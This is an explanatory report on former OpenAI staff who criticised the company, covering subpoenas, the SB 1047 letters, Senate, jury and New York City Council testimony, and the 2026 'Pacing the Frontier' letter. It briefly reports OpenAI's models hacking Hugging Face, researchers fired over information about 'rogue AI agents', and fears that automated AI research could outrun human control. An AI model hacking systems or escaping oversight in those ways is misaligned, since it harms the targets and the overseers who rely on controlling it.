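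The court at first let OpenAI look into the bid and Musk's earlier plans for the company. In August, the judge said the court was reconsidering this, "having seen the scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. At the end of the month, a federal magistrate judge blocked further discovery on the bid and on any part Meta or Zuckerberg had played in it. According to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, the magistrate judge found that those questions had to wait.

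The magistrate judge's decision was a setback for OpenAI, but only a delay, and it didn't settle whether the nonprofits had to comply with their subpoenas. No ruling on any nonprofit's own subpoena is publicly known. The judge's comment still helped the recipients, because it showed the court was already worried about how far OpenAI was going. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless received its subpoena about five weeks after the decision.

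### Whether anyone showed a tie to Musk

No document made public so far shows that Musk paid any of these groups to oppose the restructuring, and some of them have denied it in detail. Kwon had raised "transparency questions" about the Midas Project because, he said, it had formed suddenly around the time Musk sued OpenAI. According to Futurism, Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken his money. He added that it had said Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison".

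Kwon was roughly right about the timing, since nineteen months before that exchange was about March 2024, just after Musk filed his first lawsuit against OpenAI. But many people started paying closer attention to OpenAI after its board crisis in November 2023, and the Midas Project's income of less than $75,000 is hard to reconcile with the idea that one of the world's richest men was funding it.

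Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on AI safety in 2015, the same year he helped found OpenAI. This public donation gave OpenAI a better reason to question the institute than it had to question the Midas Project, but it is not evidence that Musk directed the institute's work in 2025.

The denials are not conclusive, because the recipients did not all hand over everything OpenAI asked for, and a group may not know where all of its donors' money comes from. But OpenAI made the accusation and has not published evidence to support it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reported in May 2026 that OpenAI had won the trial against Musk. By then, the documented connection between Musk and Encode was still the one Encode itself had disclosed in December 2024: a brief supporting part of his case, filed with his lawyers'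 consent.

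## Former staff as witnesses before lawmakers and a jury

Former OpenAI staff also testified in the US Senate in September 2024, before a federal jury in May 2026 and at the New York City Council in October 2026. Testifying is more demanding than signing a letter. Signatories can leave out whatever they disagree about, and some can stay anonymous. Witnesses speak under their own names, can be questioned, usually have to describe particular events, and can face prosecution for lying under oath. In court, opposing lawyers look for weaknesses in their accounts. Lawmakers can be just as hostile, but they tend to go easy on witnesses they agree with.

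### The letters about SB 1047

Before any former OpenAI staff testified, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a letter to try to influence a California bill, SB 1047. The bill would have made developers of the most advanced AI publish a safety and security protocol. It would also have protected employees who reported dangerous models to the state. On 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its author, Scott Wiener, signed by Jason Kwon. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) responded the next day with *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. They shared the letter first with Politico, according to Business Insider.

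| Issue | OpenAI | Saunders and Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Who should regulate advanced AI | The federal government, because biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security | Congress would not act in time, and the federal measures OpenAI cited would not stop a dangerous release |
| Effect on California | Companies and engineers might leave, or companies might not release models there | The bill would apply to anyone doing business in the state, and OpenAI had made a similar threat over the EU's AI law |
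| Voluntary commitments | Companies had already made them to the White House | SB 1047 would make companies show that they were keeping them |

OpenAI had a reasonable point about expertise, since a state attorney general's office knows less about biological weapons than federal agencies do. But the federal bills it said it supported would have backed a government AI safety institute, widened access to research resources and paid for education. As OpenAI described them, none would have restricted what the company could release. OpenAI spent most of its letter on who should regulate AI and hardly discussed whether it could meet the bill's requirements. This supports the two men's argument that the company had already promised to do most of what the bill required.

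Their reply about companies leaving was less complete. The bill would still have covered a company that moved its headquarters to Texas, but the company could have avoided it by not offering its models in California. OpenAI had also raised that possibility, quoting a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren.

The two men asked for less than they had in June, when the Right to Warn letter called on companies to tolerate public disclosure of confidential information about risks as a last resort. Now they praised SB 1047 for "only protecting disclosures to government officials", which they thought carefully balanced disclosure against the protection of companies' trade secrets. They may still have wanted the broader right, but they were willing to support a law without it.

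The earlier Right to Warn letter may have helped shape the bill. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), legislators expanded the bill's whistleblower protections after an Assembly committee recommended this in June, shortly after the letter and Vox's reports on the exit agreements. The timing doesn't show whether the letter or the reports mattered more. Newsom later vetoed the bill.

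Saunders and Kokotajlo could also make claims in a letter without facing immediate questions. They wrote that OpenAI had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns, and linked to an article about an interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner. OpenAI denies firing him for that reason.

### Saunders before the Senate

On 17 September 2024, Saunders testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology. He had spent three years on OpenAI's alignment team, which became the Superalignment team. His most serious specific allegation, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), was that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

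Saunders's evidence was first-hand, because he was describing what he could have done himself. It also supports Aschenbrenner's complaint about weak security. However, Saunders gave no dates, and a foreign government might not be able to exploit from outside a weakness that an employee could.

In the hearing record (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*), Saunders also said that one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity", which made it reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow researchers down. He said the company often chose a release date first and told customers about it, and that the amount of safety work then depended on the time left and on office politics. This would explain how OpenAI could have a thorough testing policy and still rush the testing.

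Some of his testimony did not depend on his having worked at OpenAI. He told senators that o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, was the first to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. He had left the company seven months before the announcement, so he was speaking mainly as an outside expert.

Saunders also gave his personal estimate of at least a 10% chance that a potentially catastrophic system would arrive within three years, by about September 2027, though he said it would probably take longer. He said many people inside OpenAI talked about similar possibilities, and that he hadn't felt comfortable working for a company that didn't take those possibilities seriously enough.

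Saunders asked for a new oversight body and for independent testing before and after a model's release, with the results shared. He also wanted the government to name an official whom employees could contact. He said that when he left OpenAI, it was unclear which part of government would understand a technical concern or be able to act on it. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher who testified beside him, agreed, saying that as a potential whistleblower you are "very much on your own" and might lose the salary you need to pay a lawyer.

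The senators were friendly. Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, praised the witnesses' courage. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, contrasted them with executives who had a financial interest in optimistic predictions. Blumenthal asked Saunders about Jan Leike's resignation, whistleblowing, incentives and regulation, but did not ask when the security weaknesses had existed or whether OpenAI had fixed them. Saunders's claims are stronger than an unsworn statement because he made them under oath, but weaker than evidence that has survived a determined challenge.

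### Campbell's evidence for Musk

Rosie Campbell faced that kind of challenge on 7 May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. She had joined the April 2025 brief that the judge refused to accept, but she could now testify in person.

She told the jury that the mission had attracted her to OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the company was "very research-focused" when she joined and people commonly talked about AGI and safety, but it became more focused on products over time. This was her impression of the company's culture, and many growing technology companies make the same change. Her testimony was relevant because OpenAI's charity had promised to put its mission before commercial success.

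Campbell had firmer evidence about the closing of both long-term safety teams. Her own team, AGI Readiness, had been particularly worried that a few companies might end up with too much power, Piedmont Exedra reported. When OpenAI closed it, about half its members left rather than take other jobs in the company, according to a trial report reposted by the website Sarkari Forms. Campbell said it would be "difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work being done".

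### The release of GPT-4 in India

Campbell also described a time when a safety process failed. Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. OpenAI had set up this board to coordinate safety with Microsoft. Campbell said the model itself posed no great risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

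Her claim is more convincing because it is modest. A review that can be skipped for a low-risk model might still work for a dangerous one, but the people responsible would have had less practice at insisting on it.

Former OpenAI insiders had already told this story several times. Kokotajlo gave a second-hand version to the New York Times in June 2024, and he and Saunders repeated it in their August letter. The letter linked to the Times article, but this added no independent support because Kokotajlo had given the newspaper the account. Helen Toner then told the Senate under oath that Microsoft had released the model to tens of thousands of users without the board's approval. She had been an OpenAI director at the time of the release, though she too referred to public reports.

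By May 2026, Toner and Campbell had both given sworn evidence about the release. Neither is known to have taken part in the decision, but their agreement makes it hard to believe Microsoft's original denial that the test used an OpenAI model. Saunders and Kokotajlo's August letter had listed the release among OpenAI's own failures, whereas Toner and Campbell said that Microsoft had gone ahead with it. OpenAI might be to blame for not stopping its partner, but that is a less serious charge than breaking its own rules.

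### Her answers under cross-examination

OpenAI's main defense was that it could not pursue its mission without enormous sums. Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. So Campbell was asked under cross-examination whether she accepted that AI needed huge amounts of computing power, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft.

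Reporters emphasized different parts of her answer. Piedmont Exedra wrote that she accepted the need for computing power to develop commercial products but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". According to TechCrunch, she acknowledged that building AGI probably required significant funding but said building a super-intelligent model without the right safety measures would not fit the mission.

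The two versions are compatible if she distinguished between building AGI and making sure it benefits humanity. A charity could pursue the second aim through research and policy work while other companies built the most powerful models. But OpenAI's founders had set out to build AGI, and the company could fairly reply that an organization without advanced models would have little influence over how others used them. Safety research also needs computing power. Members of the Superalignment team had complained of getting too little, and OpenAI could hardly have given them more without paying for it.

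Campbell's remark that xAI probably had an inferior approach to safety helped OpenAI, because Musk presented himself as the defender of its original safety mission. He had already tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported that he conceded that running an AI company for profit created "some safety risk" and that this applied to xAI. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that, while the jury was out of the room, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described.

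Campbell's comparison damaged Musk's image more than his legal argument. OpenAI could be safer than xAI and still have broken its own promises.

### Why the safety evidence did not decide the case

On 18 May, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to PBS's *Jury sides with OpenAI*. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jurors found both claims against OpenAI and its founders, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, barred by the statute of limitations. They therefore did not have to decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach.

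The safety evidence had no visible effect on this result. Campbell could describe what happened inside OpenAI until she left in 2024, but not when Musk had learned enough to sue. The jurors may have believed all of her testimony and still reached the same verdict, but they did not find that OpenAI had neglected safety. Arab News' *Elon Musk loses blockbuster OpenAI suit as jury says too late* described Musk's core arguments as "largely unaddressed".

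Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported. Unless a higher court revives the claims, no jury in this case will decide whether OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams breached the charity's duties.

### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026, Kokotajlo testified remotely to the New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills. One would give whistleblowers a share of the fines paid by AI companies that broke the law, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The other witnesses included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a month earlier, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. A photo caption in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) says Coxon once worked at OpenAI, but the reporters covering the hearing identified him only as a former Anthropic employee,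 so there is too little evidence to count him among former OpenAI staff.

Kokotajlo asked AI companies to be more open and to slow the development of their leading models. He went further than the Right to Warn letter, which had not asked anyone to slow down. He also criticized the companies' habit of moving fast and fixing problems later. But he had left OpenAI two and a half years earlier, so he had little first-hand knowledge of the models the council was worried about. Coxon's knowledge was more recent, and he received more of the coverage.

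The council put its hardest questions to the companies. Its speaker, Julie Menin, said Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to send representatives only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Their representatives and Meta's testified under oath. When Menin asked them to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". SpaceXAI, the merged company that now includes xAI, was subpoenaed but did not appear.

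Dwyer also faced a question about more recent dismissals. Dugan wrote in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue AI agents. Dwyer said she had not been involved and did not know whether that was the reason, but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. She knew too little about the case to explain how OpenAI had applied its written policy, so her answer gave the council little information beyond the policy itself.

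### How the witnesses were chosen

Lawmakers and lawyers seem to have called these people individually. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists Saunders alongside Toner, Mitchell and David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta. The subcommittee evidently wanted insiders from several companies rather than a delegation from OpenAI. There is also no public sign that former OpenAI staff put Kokotajlo forward for the New York hearing, which was due to have 14 panels and dozens of speakers.

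Musk's lawyers chose witnesses to support different parts of his case. On the day Campbell described the safety teams, the jury also watched recorded testimony from Tasha McCauley, a former director, about the board's distrust of Altman. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who charged $1,500 an hour, gave his opinion on how a charity's board should behave. To attack Altman's honesty, the lawyers cited Mira Murati, Ilya Sutskever and Toner, none of whom had signed the Right to Warn letter or joined the 2025 brief.

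The earlier joint actions probably still helped. Campbell's name was on a brief filed in Musk's case, so his lawyers knew she was willing to speak and roughly what she would say. Saunders attached the full Right to Warn letter to his Senate testimony and told senators that "I and other employees who resigned" doubted OpenAI would be ready in time. He used his invitation to pass on the group's demands, even if the group had not arranged the invitation. The letter on SB 1047 is different because Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote it together and signed it as former colleagues.

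## How large and how independent the group is

Eighteen former OpenAI employees signed by name at least one of three documents: the Right to Warn letter, the court brief and the letter to the attorneys general. Six people from OpenAI also signed the Right to Warn letter anonymously. Some of them may have signed by name in 2025, so the total is between 18 and 24 people. By comparison, 747 OpenAI employees backed Sam Altman in November 2023, and more than 1,100 employees of several AI companies signed a letter about the pace of AI development in July 2026.

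### Eighteen out of an unknown number

OpenAI is not known to have published a count of the people who have left. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, published on 30 May 2024, offers the nearest substitute, an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the exit agreement. Its writers compiled their own list of former staff, which they said was incomplete. AIWI repeats the figure from that post, so it isn't a second source.

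The estimate leaves out former employees the writers couldn't find, but it may also include people who never signed an agreement. One former employee replied that he had left before earning any equity and had never been under such a clause. Geoffrey Irving, research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute, said much the same. Kelsey Piper of Vox took this as some evidence that OpenAI had not always used the agreements. The figure is more useful as a rough minimum for how many people had left by May 2024 than as a count of signed agreements.

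Eighteen people would be 3.6% of 500. The real share was lower by April 2025, because more staff had left, including Steven Adler and Rosie Campbell. It has probably fallen further since. OpenAI had a little over 2,000 employees at the end of 2024, and LinkedIn showed 10,473 in July 2026, so the number of people who have worked there must have grown too.

The share was much higher among former staff who had studied the long-term risks of AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 of OpenAI's roughly 30 researchers in this area had left by August 2024. Five of the 18 (Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Todor Markov and Jeffrey Wu) were probably among those 14, or more than a third. Both numbers are uncertain, but they suggest that the critics were a sizeable part of the safety researchers who left, though a tiny part of OpenAI's former staff.

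The joint documents also leave out people who criticize the company on their own. Miles Brundage, who ran the AGI Readiness team, signed none of the three. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that advocates outside audits of the most advanced AI companies (Fortune, 2026). More than 30 researchers and governance experts wrote an accompanying paper with him. Like the Right to Warn signatories, he doubts that companies should judge their own safety, but he works on auditing standards instead of making accusations against OpenAI.

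### Why most former employees stay out of it

Some former employees are presumably content with OpenAI. It's hard to say how many, because contented people have little reason to announce it.

Beth Barnes of METR listed confidentiality first among the obstacles in her reply to *Canaries*. Former staff who respect their secrecy agreements can criticize the company using only public information, which an outsider could do just as well, so the agreements most restrict the people with the most to add.

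Barnes also described ways for a company to punish a critic without going to court. It might become less willing to do joint research, tell its staff false stories about the critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Pressure on friends would work even on someone who had sold all their equity and wanted nothing more from OpenAI.

Equity is a more direct restraint on those who still have it, since they need the company's permission to sell. Even people who wanted to get rid of it found it hard to do so. Barnes sold hers in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, and would have sold earlier if she had had more opportunities to sell. She had signed a binding pledge in 2021 to give away 80% of it, but OpenAI would not let her donate the equity itself or transfer it to another employee.

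A new job can also be a reason for silence. *Canaries* found at least 12 former employees working on AI policy and six on safety evaluations, and described this as alarming. Jacob Hilton argued that such people usually avoid attacking particular companies anyway, so as not to look partisan. He is probably right about most of them, but another commenter pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether an official is keeping quiet to stay neutral or because of a contract.

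Paul Christiano, one of the people the post named, has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety and security committee, which oversees safety practices across the company. He now has more formal power over OpenAI's safety work than any of the 18 signatories. Alumni who want to influence the company may reasonably conclude that an official position would give them more influence than signing an open letter.

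Others share the critics' worries but disagree with their methods. The clearest example is Joshua Achiam, who called the Right to Warn letter a serious mistake, though he was still at OpenAI at the time. Observers could easily mistake former employees who think as he does for people with no concerns.

### Where the critics work now

The latest evidence for several of the 18 comes from the signatures on the July 2026 letter Pacing the Frontier. A GitHub user copied the list of names and employers on 28 July, the day the letter came out (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

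| Person | Present work | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Executive director, AI Futures Project | AIWI, 2026 |
| Jacob Hilton | Executive director, Alignment Research Center | AIWI, 2026 |
| William Saunders | Anthropic | Signature, 28 July 2026 |
| Daniel Ziegler | Anthropic | Signature, 28 July 2026 |
| Todor Markov | Anthropic | Signature, 28 July 2026 |
| Carroll Wainwright | An organization he has not named, since August 2024 | AIWI, 2026, from his LinkedIn page |

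At least three of the 18 work for one of OpenAI's main competitors. None of the three signed the letter to the attorneys general.

### Whether a job at a rival explains the criticism

OpenAI responded to the court brief by mentioning that some of the former employees worked at Anthropic, which hinted at a conflict of interest. The full argument would be that if the restructuring had been blocked, OpenAI could have lost part of SoftBank's $40 billion, and Anthropic and its employees would have benefited. This is a fair reason to read the brief with some care.

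Two of the three, Saunders and Ziegler, signed the Right to Warn letter before they joined Anthropic, so they were not defending an employer at the time. They might have hoped to work there, but they were demanding that staff at AI companies, including Anthropic, be free to publish confidential information, which was unlikely to help them get hired.

Markov's claim to independence is weaker because he already worked at Anthropic when he accused Altman of lying. But he may have taken the job because of his opinion of OpenAI. A researcher who distrusts OpenAI and still wants to work on the most advanced models has few employers to choose from, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Still, working there could make it harder for him to change his mind, and Anthropic employees have little incentive to conclude that OpenAI is no worse. How readily the three men criticize Anthropic would be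 a better test of their independence.

Kokotajlo and Hilton work for nonprofits, not competitors, but nonprofits have interests too. An organization that forecasts dangerous AI gets more attention and probably more money when people believe the danger is close. This is a weaker conflict than owning a competitor's shares, and Kokotajlo held his opinions before he had the job. Hilton, however, also has a tie to OpenAI, because Christiano, who founded the center Hilton runs, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

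The organizers could have made these interests easier to judge. *Not for Private Gain* lists the law professors' universities and the former employees' years at OpenAI, but not the former employees' current employers or whether they held equity. The critics of OpenAI's governance might reasonably have disclosed their own financial interests, since they were asking its directors to have none.

### Whether equity makes critics more believable

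Markov had both OpenAI equity and a job at a rival, Goldman reported. These create opposite incentives. People generally give more weight to a statement that could cost the speaker money, and by that standard his equity makes him more believable.

The argument is strongest when critics are likely to lose money by speaking out. A brief supported by twelve former employees, which the judge could ignore, was unlikely to change the company's value much. Investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion in February 2024 and $300 billion by the time of the brief, so a critic who had kept their equity through the first year of public criticism would have become much richer. Kokotajlo took the greater risk in 2024, when he refused to sign the exit agreement and believed that refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth.

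The critics' demand about profits is better evidence that equity did not determine their position. The April 2025 signatories asked the attorneys general to keep the cap on returns, which limited what both employees and investors could earn. Any signatory who still owned OpenAI equity was asking the state to limit their own possible gains. Hilton disclosed in 2024 that he had a financial interest in the company. He may have sold it before April 2025, and the cap may have been too high to affect him, but it's difficult to find a selfish motive in his request.

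Whether a critic works for a rival or holds OpenAI equity also matters less for claims that other people can check. Saunders told the Senate that engineers could have bypassed the controls on OpenAI's models. His later employer doesn't affect whether that was true, and OpenAI could answer the claim with records. The weight of Markov's opinion of Altman's honesty depends much more on whether one trusts Markov.

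### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published the largest joint appeal covered in this report. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. They wrote that competition kept any single company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

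The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Fortune (2026) noted that they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to slow AI progress and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

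The request was deliberately mild. Zvi, who supported it, stressed that the signatories wanted the government to prepare a way to slow AI, not to slow it immediately. This let people sign for different reasons. Danny Sawyer, a scientist at Google, thought an attempt to control the pace of AI could easily do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the threat.

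### Whether mass signing needs management's support

| Letter | Signatories | Share of OpenAI's staff at the time | OpenAI's executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, November 2023 | 747 OpenAI employees | 97% | Several signed, and it asked for Altman's return |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13, including four current OpenAI employees | Less than 0.5% | Did not accept the demands |
| Court brief, April 2025 | 12 former employees | None | Opposed |
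| Letter to the attorneys general, April 2025 | 35 people, including ten former employees, and two organizations | None | Opposed |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 at launch, including 330 at OpenAI | About 3% | Several signed, and the company endorsed it |

Executives supported both letters that drew hundreds of signatures, but none of the three critical documents. This fits the idea that employees sign in large numbers only when executives approve. The board's approval was not needed in 2023, when the signatories defied it even though it had legal authority over everyone at the company.

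The percentages make the idea less convincing. OpenAI endorsed the 2026 letter and its chief scientist signed it, but about 97% of the staff did not sign. Company approval seems to remove an obstacle to signing without giving most people a reason to sign. In 2023 the staff had strong reasons to act because they thought their jobs, their work and a lucrative share sale were at risk.

Differences between companies give the idea some support. Zvi quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by LinkedIn headcounts on the day of publication:

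| Company | Signatures | Headcount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic had the highest signing rate, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too. But people who worry about AI risk may be more likely to work at Anthropic, which would produce a high rate even if Amodei had no influence. Google's rate is doubtful because its signatories include people from its cloud and other businesses, while the headcount used, 10,219, is far too small to cover all of Google.

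The companies' endorsements can't explain most of the signatures unless staff knew of them in advance. The letter had 1,134 signatories when it appeared, and Notebookcheck counted 1,293 two days later, so at most 159 people, about an eighth of the later total, could have signed after reading the public statements. Senior colleagues' signatures may have had more influence, but the list doesn't show who signed first.

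Even with this support, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Many of them worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive agreed with them. They may have feared strangers online, a future employer or the government more than their current manager. In 2024, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously, which is consistent with a greater fear of their own company.

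The small number of signatures on the critical documents is weak evidence of how many OpenAI employees agreed with them or would have signed. Only former staff joined the court brief, and nobody still at the company signed the letter to the attorneys general. It isn't known whether the organizers asked current employees. Some current employees did sign the Right to Warn letter, but its organizers may have had less than three weeks to find them and could hardly advertise it inside OpenAI.

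The subject also matters, because the 2026 signatories accused no company of wrongdoing and asked the government to solve a problem that their employers also complained about. They wrote a few days after news that OpenAI's models had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and one signatory at Meta cited the hack as a warning. Executives and employees may have signed for the same reasons, without one group leading the other. Management's support probably helped, but nobody has tested how many current staff would sign a direct criticism of their employer if it were safe.

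### What part the alumni had in the 2026 letter

Saunders, Ziegler and Markov signed Pacing the Frontier as employees of Anthropic. There is no public evidence that they or the other 15 named critics organized or drafted it. Kokotajlo and Hilton did not sign, but the letter was for employees of AI companies and both work for nonprofits, so nothing can be inferred from their absence.

Counting anyone who once worked at OpenAI, alumni were prominent among the signatories. Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark had left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had led the Superalignment team together. Leike was on the first day's list, and Notebookcheck named Sutskever as a signatory. Neither of them had signed any of the three earlier documents by name.

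The list also includes people who left OpenAI quietly in 2024. Goldman reported the departures of Steven Bills and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, among others, without any explanation from them. Neither signed the earlier appeals by name, but both signed in 2026. They may have cared about the risks of moving too fast even while they were silent about OpenAI, though they could also have become more worried between 2024 and 2026. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who also left in 2024, had not signed the earlier appeals by name either. By 2026 he was chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, and he wrote beside his signature that AI companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

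Achiam also signed, two years after he called the Right to Warn letter a mistake. He was unsure what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed both letters.

Kokotajlo responded from outside by publishing new estimates of how likely the world was to handle advanced AI well. Zvi described him as substantially more optimistic. Kokotajlo said he had changed his estimates largely because of that day's news, but also because of evidence from the previous two months. Jacob Coxon, who later testified at the same New York hearing as Kokotajlo, had signed the letter while still at Anthropic.
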